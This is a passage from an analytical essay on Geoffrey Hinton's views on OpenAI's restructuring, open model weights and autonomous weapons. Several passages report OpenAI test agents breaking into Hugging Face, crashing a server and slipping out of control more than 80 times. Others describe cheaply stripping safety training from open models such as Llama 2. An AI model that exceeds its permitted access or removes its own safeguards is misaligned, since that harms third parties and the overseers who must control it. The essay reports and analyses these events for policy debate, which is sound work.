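On 23 April Hinton and dozens of others published "Not for Private Gain", an open letter asking Jennings and Bonta to stop the restructuring. The signatories included ten people who had worked at OpenAI, several law professors, and two other Nobel laureates, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The letter is mostly a legal argument, and nothing in it is specifically Hinton's.

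OpenAI announced on 5 May that the non-profit would stay in control after all, but it left many details unclear. On 4 August Hinton joined more than 100 signatories of a third document, which put seven questions to the company. According to Encode (2025), they asked about:

1. OpenAI's legal duty to put its charitable mission first;
2. whether the non-profit would lose power;
3. directors' financial conflicts of interest;
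4. the caps on investors' profits;
5. the commercial use of AGI;
6. OpenAI's commitment to its Charter;
7. the agreement under which the non-profit ran its for-profit subsidiary.

Encode's press release listed Hinton first among the signatories but didn't quote him. Its accusation that OpenAI was "playing a shell game with the keys to humanity's future" came from Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer.

### Why the signatories thought control had no price

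The April letter relied on Oberly v. Kirby, a 1991 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. If they do something that clearly threatens it, they go beyond the charity's legal powers, even if none of them stands to gain. The signatories pointed out that OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity, and that building AGI is only one means of doing so. They concluded that the charity couldn't lawfully hand over the company most likely to build AGI.

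They thought a fair price wouldn't solve this, because the charity could not use the money to buy the same influence over AGI elsewhere. They asked readers to imagine a non-profit, founded to make nuclear technology safe, selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a business in 1943 to pursue other good causes. People who donated to make AGI safe had not given their money for other causes, such as hospitals.

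They also suspected that OpenAI would pay the charity nothing for control. The company had said the charity would exchange its existing economic interest for shares. If that interest was worth $30 billion and the charity received $30 billion in shares, none of the shares would be payment for control.

The legal argument is strong, but "no sale price" is probably an overstatement. A charity with tens of billions of dollars could fund a great deal of safety research, which would fit OpenAI's purpose far better than hospitals would. Control was also worth less than it looked, because the board had dismissed Altman but failed to keep him out. The signatories partly recognised this when they asked the attorneys general to ensure that the board had its own staff, budget and information, as well as its formal powers.

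### OpenAI's case

OpenAI said it needed more money than investors would provide on unusual terms. It had good evidence for this. Investors in its latest $40 billion funding round could withdraw half the money if it didn't restructure by the end of 2025, Booth reported. The company added in a court filing that competitors could offer ordinary shares to the skilled people it wanted to hire. A spokesperson told Booth that the non-profit would be "strengthened", and that Anthropic and Musk's xAI were public benefit corporations that didn't support a non-profit.

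The need for money is a real reason for the restructuring. A charity that controls a bankrupt laboratory would have no influence over AGI, and OpenAI's Charter states that the organisation must be at the cutting edge to be effective.

The signatories answered that the founders had deliberately accepted a competitive disadvantage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode compared OpenAI to a conservation charity that asks to become a logging company because other logging companies exist. The signatories also doubted that humanity would be better off if OpenAI won the race, citing its broken promise on computing power for safety and reports that it had rushed its safety tests. They said that if the worry was that China might get there first, OpenAI could help another American laboratory.

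Their best point was that OpenAI hadn't explained why it needed to remove the non-profit's control as well as the profit caps. Investors had complained about the caps, and a company can drop those while a non-profit still appoints its directors. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, with the non-profit still formally in charge. By then the caps were gone and the non-profit's control was much narrower, so this doesn't show that the 2019 structure could have raised as much.

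### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Hinton did not sign, compares the result with the two earlier arrangements.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
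| Non-profit's control | Ran the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the non-profit's control of the whole business | Almost none over the business | Over the non-profit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Board with an independent majority | Promised | Not mentioned | Required |
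| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist | In the Charter | Not mentioned | Charter kept, but the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Profits above the caps | Belonged to the non-profit | No | No |
| Non-profit's stake | About 2%, according to 2023 reports | About $30 billion, or 9 to 19%, according to reports | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

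The stake implies a value for the whole company of:

$130 billion / 0.26 = $500 billion

Fortune reported that Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and access to its technology, including AGI, until 2032.

Whether the charity made a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The company hasn't published the details of its caps, so suppose that under the old structure the charity would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion in profits and everything above that. If total profits came to $500 billion, it would have got $10 billion under the old structure and would get $130 billion under the new one. If they came to $10 trillion, the comparison would be:

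- old structure: 2% × $1 trillion + $9 trillion = $9.02 trillion
- new structure: 26% × $10 trillion = $2.6 trillion

Under these hypothetical caps, the charity does better with the old structure once profits pass about $1.3 trillion. The founders designed the caps for a future in which AGI made a few investors extremely rich, and in that future the restructuring leaves the public much worse off.

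The right to more shares makes up for some of this, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many. It takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this gives the charity a financial reason to prefer speed when caution would be better.

#### The conditions

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions. The most important is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

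Other conditions make OpenAI easier to monitor. It must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, make senior staff available to the attorney general every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control. It must also give the non-profit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge.

The biggest weakness is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the non-profit except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was also a director of the company. The non-profit's power to appoint the company's directors means little if its own directors are appointing themselves. The agreement gave the non-profit a year to find a second director who would serve only on its own board, and it requires directors who serve on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties.

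Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, so they might remove a director they think takes the mission too seriously. The company's board also decides which of its members count as independent.

### How much did the letters contribute?

The attorneys general became involved before Hinton did. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, nearly three months before his statement for Encode, and Bonta told Fortune that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. The Delaware Department of Justice (2025), in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, credits OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, also said the company had made several changes because of its talks with them. The officials had an interest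 in taking credit, and OpenAI had an interest in pleasing its regulators, but the dates support this account.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to leave some power with the non-profit. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that in February 2025, two months before the open letter, the company was considering giving the non-profit special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. The deadline set by OpenAI's investors probably helped the attorneys general too. A long court fight would have put $20 billion at risk, so even a credible threat to object was enough to make concessions worthwhile.

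The case that the letters made a difference rests on their timing and content. OpenAI changed its plan 12 days after the April letter appeared, but a company is unlikely to redesign itself that quickly, so the letter may at most have settled an argument already under way. Of the six safeguards the signatories asked the attorneys general to preserve, four survived in some form. One was the Charter, with its promise to stop and assist, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called "one of the key concessions that we got". But anyone reviewing OpenAI's commitments would have looked at its Charter even without a letter.

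The two safeguards that disappeared were the profit caps and the non-profit's right to govern AGI. These mattered most to investors, which suggests that the opposition succeeded mainly where investors had little to lose.

Hinton's own contribution is even harder to isolate. His name helped get the letters into the news, and TIME mentioned him before any other signatory. Others did the detailed legal work, and a coalition of more than 60 Californian charities, unions and other groups was lobbying Bonta at the same time. Public opposition probably made it harder for the attorneys general to accept a weak deal, and Hinton's part in this was probably useful but small.

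### The jury's verdict

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and wanted Altman removed from the board and $150 billion paid to a charitable trust. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't have control.

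On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue and did so in 2024, but the jury found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

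The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They didn't decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines the argument Hinton had endorsed.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge said so much evidence supported this finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Even if he won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial.

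### Has OpenAI kept its commitments?

The trial produced the best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has some effect. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company hadn't resisted. He didn't say which models were involved or why the committee was worried, so it's impossible to tell whether the delays prevented any harm.

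The testimony of Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less encouraging. He described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the non-profit is supposed to check the company's safety decisions under the agreement with the attorneys general.

Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each condition that September and judged that OpenAI was meeting, or probably meeting, most of them. It gave its harshest rating, "potentially noncompliant", to conditions including the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters and the duty to give the non-profit enough resources. The campaign found no public sign that the non-profit employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. OpenAI hadn't yet published its first annual report, but still had some weeks to do so.

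The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious test of the arrangement. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI was still testing the model internally. The committee could have demanded safer testing, but only if it knew of the problem.

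OpenAI met one of the outstanding conditions on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, who gave the Hinton Lectures two months later, to the non-profit's board alone. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano also joined the safety committee and said that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He and Kolter are still only two of the non-profit's 11 directors.

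Some of the other directors have business interests that could affect their judgement. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of the agreement's first year by critics, cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are large customers of OpenAI.

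Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that ranks the non-profit as the biggest charity in the United States. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.6% of its $167 billion. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% a year. That rule doesn't apply to OpenAI's charity, but if it did, the charity would have to spend more than $8 billion. New foundations normally spend slowly, but this is harder to defend when the foundation's company expects to build AGI very soon, because money that arrives after AGI can't make up for control lost before it.

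Bonta, the California Attorney General, has since sued both the non-profit and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed his investigation. The lawsuit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement, so it won't settle how far a court would enforce the conditions OpenAI accepted.

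## Why does Hinton oppose releasing model weights, and does the evidence support him?

Hinton thinks companies are crazy to publish the weights of their large models, because criminals who could never afford to train such a model can download one, fine-tune it for their own purposes and keep it for good. He is right that this is possible and costs little. There is much less evidence that open weights have already made a catastrophe more likely. The best open model now comes from China and is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so an American ban would achieve little of what he wants.

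Hinton has argued against open release since soon after GPT-4 came out, when Tech Monitor reported his view that people were more likely to exploit language models whose code was freely available. In the autumn of 2023, Yann LeCun asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," Hinton replied, according to Benzinga.

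Hinton made the best-known version of this argument on 9 February 2024, at a conference held by the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) quote him in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* as saying that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. He had just said that slowing AI down was no longer feasible, and he wanted regulators to stop these releases instead.

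That August he told a conference in Las Vegas that "cyber criminals grab those weights and fine-tune it" (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*). In his Nobel Prize interview in December he made the same point about engineered viruses. His latest position is harder to establish. An AI-written summary of an August 2026 panel, Performance Golf's *AI Researchers Advocate for Openness Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), describes him as still sceptical of open weights but aware of how common they are, which is weak evidence that he has softened.

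The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. Hinton himself told One Decision in 2025 that nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI is mostly very good, and no model available in 2024 could have destroyed a city. The comparison works better if weights are likened to the ingredients of a bomb. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling enriched uranium, which is very hard to make, and trained weights are the hardest part of an AI system to make.

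### Who pays for the expensive part

Training a large language model can cost more than $100 million, according to Buntz, but undoing its safety training costs very little. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, with a single chip and a budget of less than $200.

Llama 2 was cheaper to train than the models Buntz had in mind, so the two figures shouldn't be compared directly. Meta reported using about 1.7 million chip-hours on the largest version. At $2 an hour, that comes to $3.4 million, and the ratio is:

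$3,400,000 / $200 = 17,000

Training a model always costs vastly more than fine-tuning it, though the ratio varies because larger models cost more to train and to fine-tune. Hinton explained why in an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post. He said that after a model learns to predict text, the training on people's ratings is "fairly superficial", so somebody else can take the same model and shape it differently.

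The $200 fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing requests but gave it no new abilities. Adding knowledge about viruses that a model lacks takes data and expertise that few criminals have. Hinton tends not to distinguish between removing refusals and adding abilities when he says that bad actors can fine-tune models "for all sorts of bad things". His argument is strongest for abilities that a model already has but has been trained not to use.

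Criminals also need hardware to run the model, but this isn't much of an obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them at the same $2 an hour per chip would cost $26 an hour.

People no longer need to remove the safeguards themselves, because they can download models that others have already altered not to refuse requests. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 of these models, up from about 600 in 2024. Many are probably variants of the same few originals, and plenty of their users only want to write violent fiction. The count is evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, but it doesn't measure how much harm results.

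A release is also permanent. If a company discovers that its chatbot is helping hackers, it can retrain the model or close the hackers' accounts, but it has no such control over a copy on somebody else's computer. It also couldn't stop that copy if the danger came from the model itself, and even SB 1047 didn't require developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled.

### Faults that readers can't find

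Supporters of open weights often appeal to the history of open-source software. Programmers publish their code, thousands of strangers read it, and some find and fix mistakes the original programmers missed. Much of the internet runs on software made safer in this way.

Model weights differ from ordinary software because nobody wrote the rules they contain. Hinton told One Decision that someone can change how ordinary software behaves by editing a few lines of code. A file of weights may contain a trillion numbers, with no labels to show which ones help with nerve agents.

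Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who disagrees with Hinton about a great deal, makes a similar distinction. He writes in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that open-source software offers transparency and the freedom to change anything, while open weights offer neither in full. Users can run the model and train it further, but they can't see how it was made. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who signed the SB 1047 letter with Hinton, has spent much of his career defending openness online. Yet Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* reports that he called the comparison with open-source software "an obviously fallacious argument", though he thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk.

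Open model weights do differ from open-source software, but less than Hinton's allies suggest. Researchers who have the weights can measure how a model represents an idea, look for hidden behaviour and test ways of making it safer. They can do very little of this through a chat window. But they can't send a repair to everyone who has a copy. Software has a milder version of this problem. Many people never install updates, but most of them want their software to be secure, whereas a criminal who has removed a model's safeguards doesn't want them restored.

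One remedy is fully open-source AI, which would let outsiders examine the training data and code as well as the weights. The computer scientist James Landay argues for this in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). It would help researchers find out why a model behaves badly, but it would do nothing to stop anyone misusing it.

### The case for release

Meta made open weights a major issue in February 2023, when it released LLaMA, one of the first large language models whose weights outsiders could obtain from a big company. LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, has said that "the future has to be open source", and in the argument that October he accused some technology leaders of a superiority complex. He wrote that these leaders thought it was fine for themselves to build powerful AI "but not okay if the populace does it" (quoted by VentureBeat). He accepted that some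 of them were sincerely worried.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, was harsher, telling an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks to provoke strict regulation and shut down competition. He wrote that his greatest fear for AI was that "overhyped risks" such as extinction would lead to rules that suppressed open source. Hinton replied that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat didn't fit the idea of a corporate conspiracy.

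Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. LeCun and Ng both signed it. The signatories admitted that people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight corporate control could protect society. They wanted openness for independent research, public accountability, and easier entry for new companies. They asked for a range of approaches and didn't claim that every model should be public.

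#### Competition

If only a few companies have powerful models, they can charge what they like and decide what customers may do with them. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Open models also limit what other companies can charge, because customers can switch. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

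The long-term effect is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 listed the effect of open weights on competition as a key gap in the evidence. A giant company can afford to give away a model in order to sell something else, and a start-up that hoped to sell models might then go out of business.

#### Concentrated power

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the choice as between free yeomen and "corporate serfs". If AI comes to run most of the economy, people who can only rent it will depend on whatever rules its owners set, whereas people who download a model will have their own copy.

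This objection should trouble Hinton more than most people, because he distrusts the companies' owners. On One Decision, he called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg oligarchs and asked, "Do you trust them in charge of it?" Keeping weights secret leaves men like them in charge. Hinton would answer that governments should regulate the companies, which is at least possible when there are only a few of them. But he also thinks governments are becoming more authoritarian and less willing to regulate.

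#### Good AI against bad AI

In his question about Skynet, LeCun implied that widely available AI would help defend people against a malicious system. Hinton replied sarcastically that the good guys "will always have bigger ones than the bad guys". But he later hoped that benevolent AI would control malicious AI, which also depends on the good guys having bigger systems.

Hinton can still consistently oppose open weights, since each release gives attackers something closer to what defenders have. The argument also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. In computer security, a good model can find flaws for people who want to repair them as well as for those who want to exploit them. Attackers have a much bigger advantage in biology, because one person may soon be able to design a virus in a few weeks, while vaccinating a country takes many people many months.

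### How much does a release add?

Nearly everything dangerous that a model can do was possible in some way before. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, therefore proposes judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. The test has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also sets out:

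1. Specify the threat: who would use the model, and to do what.
2. Estimate how big the risk is without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Produce evidence of how much the release would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model may add little to the already large risk from fake bank emails, because gangs write millions of them by hand and spam filters work on them whoever wrote them. The existing risk from home-made biological viruses is low because few people have the skill to make them. Even a small amount of help from a model could matter a great deal there, because defences are slow.

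Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several of them. This was a fair criticism of Hinton in early 2024, when he was comparing models to nuclear weapons without going through any of these steps. They also rated the marginal risk low for AI that finds software flaws automatically, but two years later OpenAI's agents were exploiting flaws to break into Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that the risk would change as models improved.

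The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, used the same approach in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but it works only if the government acts before a dangerous model is published.

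The test also has a flaw that matters more as releases become frequent. Suppose each new open model raises the chance of a disaster by 10% compared with the last one. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the risk is:

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times the original

The *International AI Safety Report* compares the gradual build-up of risk from successive model releases to boiling a frog. It recommends that companies and regulators set a maximum acceptable risk before they start measuring how much each release adds. Without a fixed limit, every developer can argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of a model another developer released a month earlier. Better defences can also keep the added risk low.

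### Testing the worst case

OpenAI carried out the most thorough public test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open models, in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company simulated a well-funded attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They gave it access to a web browser for the biology training and used security puzzles for the hacking.

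The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both subjects. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it didn't advance the state of the art by much. OpenAI decided it could release the weights.

This is a much better basis for a release than testing only the safety-trained version of the model and assuming nobody will modify it. It directly addresses Hinton's objection about fine-tuning, and the result was reassuring for that model at that time. But the company that ran the test also wanted to publish the model, and it could try only the methods its researchers thought of. Attackers will have years to find better methods and better tools to use with the model.

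*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Safety training may be superficial because it leaves that knowledge in place. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each and removed documents about biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

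They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on as many as 300 million *tokens*, or fragments of text, about biological threats, roughly the length of 3,000 books. The filtered models resisted the attacks far better than models with safeguards added after training, and they did as well as before on unrelated subjects.

This is good evidence that a released model need not be defenceless, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it. An attacker with the right documents or a search tool could therefore get around much of the protection. The experiment also used small models, and a frontier model might work out some of what its developers left out.

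Filtering training data is also a poor defence against Hinton's other fear, cyberattacks, because developers can't remove the knowledge needed for hacking without removing most of what makes a model good at programming. By contrast, they lose little that customers want when they remove papers about making viruses more contagious.

### Misuse so far

The best-documented harm from open weights, which Hinton rarely mentions, is the use of image models to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in October 2023 that offenders were using openly available models to do this. The marginal-risk test supports restriction here, because a company that runs an image model on its own servers can block such requests and report the people who make them.

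Licences don't stop people who are willing to ignore them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on one of Meta's Llama models, although the licence banned military use. The model was already old, so it probably gave them little, but Meta had no way to take it back.

Keeping models closed hasn't prevented misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei has said that the laboratories' own records show people already trying to misuse closed models for cyber and biological attacks. Supporters of release can fairly say that secrecy alone doesn't keep a model away from hackers. But Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the accounts, which nobody could have done if the group had been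 running an open model on its own machines.

No one appears to have traced a mass-casualty attack to an open model, which is somewhat reassuring given how many people have downloaded them. But this evidence is limited, because nobody keeps records of what people do with a model on their own computers, and the models that could help most with an attack are very recent.

### What a three-month lag means

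Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. He used benchmark scores, which can overstate a model's ability if its developers trained it with the tests in mind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

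These numbers give a rough idea of how much warning the world gets. When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, the lag is the time left before anyone can download the same ability without safeguards:

months of exposure = months needed to prepare − months of lag

If companies need a year to repair the flaws that a new kind of hacking model can find, a lag of six and a half months leaves them exposed for five and a half. A three-month lag would leave them exposed for nine.

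If downloadable models lag by six to seven months, one could match OpenAI's agents by January or February 2027, counting from the date of the Hugging Face attack. It may take longer, because Epoch measures the gap to models the public can use and OpenAI was testing an internal one. A match would still come well within the period in which Hinton expects an AI "Chernobyl".

Biology is more worrying. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards on Claude Opus 4, it was worried about people with only "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, according to a passage quoted in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. That was more than 18 months ago, and the best open models are now far more capable overall than Opus 4 was. Whether they are equally good at biology depends on their training data. But unless their developers filtered that data carefully, Hinton's warning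 about a single person with a grudge, which was far-fetched when he first made it, is now reasonable.

A short lag between closed and open models can also be an argument against Hinton. If everybody will have an ability in three months anyway, a company that withholds its weights gives up the benefits of release and delays the ability's spread by only three months. That's true for one company acting alone, but the lag is short only because a few companies, most of them Chinese, keep spending large sums on models and giving them away. If they stopped, the lag would grow quickly, since hobbyists can't train a frontier model.

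### Could one country stop it?

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American ones. Microsoft organised a letter in reply, dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models aren't inherently safe, because people can break into them or misuse them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). He had a commercial reason to say so, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

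Anthropic was the best-known company not to sign, but Amodei didn't ask for a ban either. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought open weights were riskier than closed ones, because they lack safeguards. But he wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

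Raschka's figures support him. If the United States had banned American companies from publishing weights, Ergo would not exist, and criminals would use Kimi, which is better. The gap between open and closed models would still be three months. American researchers and small companies would lose the most and become more dependent on Chinese models.

A country acting alone could do more by lengthening the lag. Anthropic wants the government to crack down on *distillation*, in which one company trains its model to imitate the outputs of another's. It says distillation can bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of the American frontier even though they have fewer chips, whose export the United States also restricts. Hinton helped develop the technique at Google and published it with Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean in 2015. Distillation is awkward for his position because it lets others copy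 some of a model's ability from its answers even when its weights stay secret. Anthropic has an obvious interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but it could still be right about the effect.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on risk. A developer might offer a new model only through its own servers at first, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them once defenders had caught up. This would keep most of the benefits that Ng and Mozilla care about and restrict only the few models with dangerous abilities. It is a better policy than Hinton's blanket opposition, but like an American ban, it would work only if Moonshot followed it too.

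Achieving what Hinton wants would therefore require the United States and China to agree not to publish models above a certain level of danger. This would be easier to check than most agreements about AI, because anyone can see when a company puts its weights on the internet. Hinton has said that monitoring what other countries develop, by contrast, would require access to all their servers. An agreement would not remove the models already in circulation. It would also make secret weights more valuable to thieves, so laboratories would have to guard their weights far better than now.

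## What has Hinton asked for on autonomous weapons and military AI?

For more than a decade Hinton asked governments to ban weapons that choose their own targets. In June 2026 he told NBC News that the war in Ukraine had made the question "much more complicated", according to Business Insider's *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026). He is still uneasy about AI in war, but now finds it very hard to argue that one country should refuse to use such weapons if modern warfare depends on them.

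Hinton left the United States in the 1980s partly to avoid military funding. In October 2013 he endorsed his first open letter on autonomous weapons, which more than 270 engineers and scientists backed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Nobel laureate in Physics raises concerns about killer robots*. In July 2015 he and nearly 35,000 other people signed a letter that called a military AI arms race "a bad idea". In 2017 he and other experts signed a letter telling Canada's prime minister that autonomous weapons crossed a "clear moral line".

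He kept asking after he left Google. In October 2023, he called on governments to commit to not building battlefield robots, Fortune (2023) reported, speaking on the American programme *60 Minutes*. He objects to weapons "that decide by themselves who to kill or maim". That definition excludes drones that a pilot steers by remote control and software that only recommends targets to an officer.

### Dead robots instead of body bags

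Hinton's main argument is that autonomous weapons would make it easier for rich countries to invade poor ones. He told Bernie Sanders that the weapons would remove "one of the main barriers" to such invasions, according to NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers*. He thinks rich countries hesitate to invade because their own citizens come home in body bags. With autonomous weapons they would instead have "dead robots coming back", as Briefly's *The godfather of AI says the tech is making war easier* quotes him, and arms makers would be delighted because the robots would be expensive to replace.

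The United States' use of remotely piloted drones gives this some support. It has killed people in Pakistan and Yemen for years without sending in an army, which American voters would probably have opposed. But invading a country also requires holding its cities, which no robot can do yet. Fear of casualties also restrains some governments much more than others. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine even though hundreds of thousands of its soldiers have been killed or wounded. Autonomous weapons would therefore remove a barrier mainly for democracies, where voters can punish a leader for soldiers' deaths.

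Cheap drones can also help the country under attack. Hinton has pointed out that a $500 drone can destroy a tank worth millions. Suppose the tank costs $5 million and only one drone in twenty gets through:

20 drones × $500 = $10,000 per tank destroyed

The invader loses 500 times what the defender spends. "Ukraine is surviving because of drones," Hinton told NBC.

People still pilot or direct most of Ukraine's drones, as Business Insider noted, so the war is better evidence for the usefulness of drones than of autonomy. The distinction is less clear when Russia jams the radio link, because a drone with the right software can then keep following a target its pilot has already chosen. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would allow this, so Hinton could have kept his old position and still supported Ukraine's defence. His change of mind makes more sense if he expects that armies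 will soon gain an advantage by removing the pilot altogether, which a country fighting for its survival would find hard to refuse.

### Will rules come only after a disaster?

In 2024 Hinton predicted that countries would not reach an agreement like the Geneva Conventions for autonomous weapons until very nasty things had happened. According to Kyiv Post, he compares these weapons to chemical weapons, which governments restricted after the horrors of the First World War.

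Governments did try to limit chemical weapons before the First World War, but their rule was too narrow. In 1899 several European powers promised not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead and argued that this broke no rule because cylinders weren't projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries could legally keep stocks of them until a much stronger treaty took effect in 1997.

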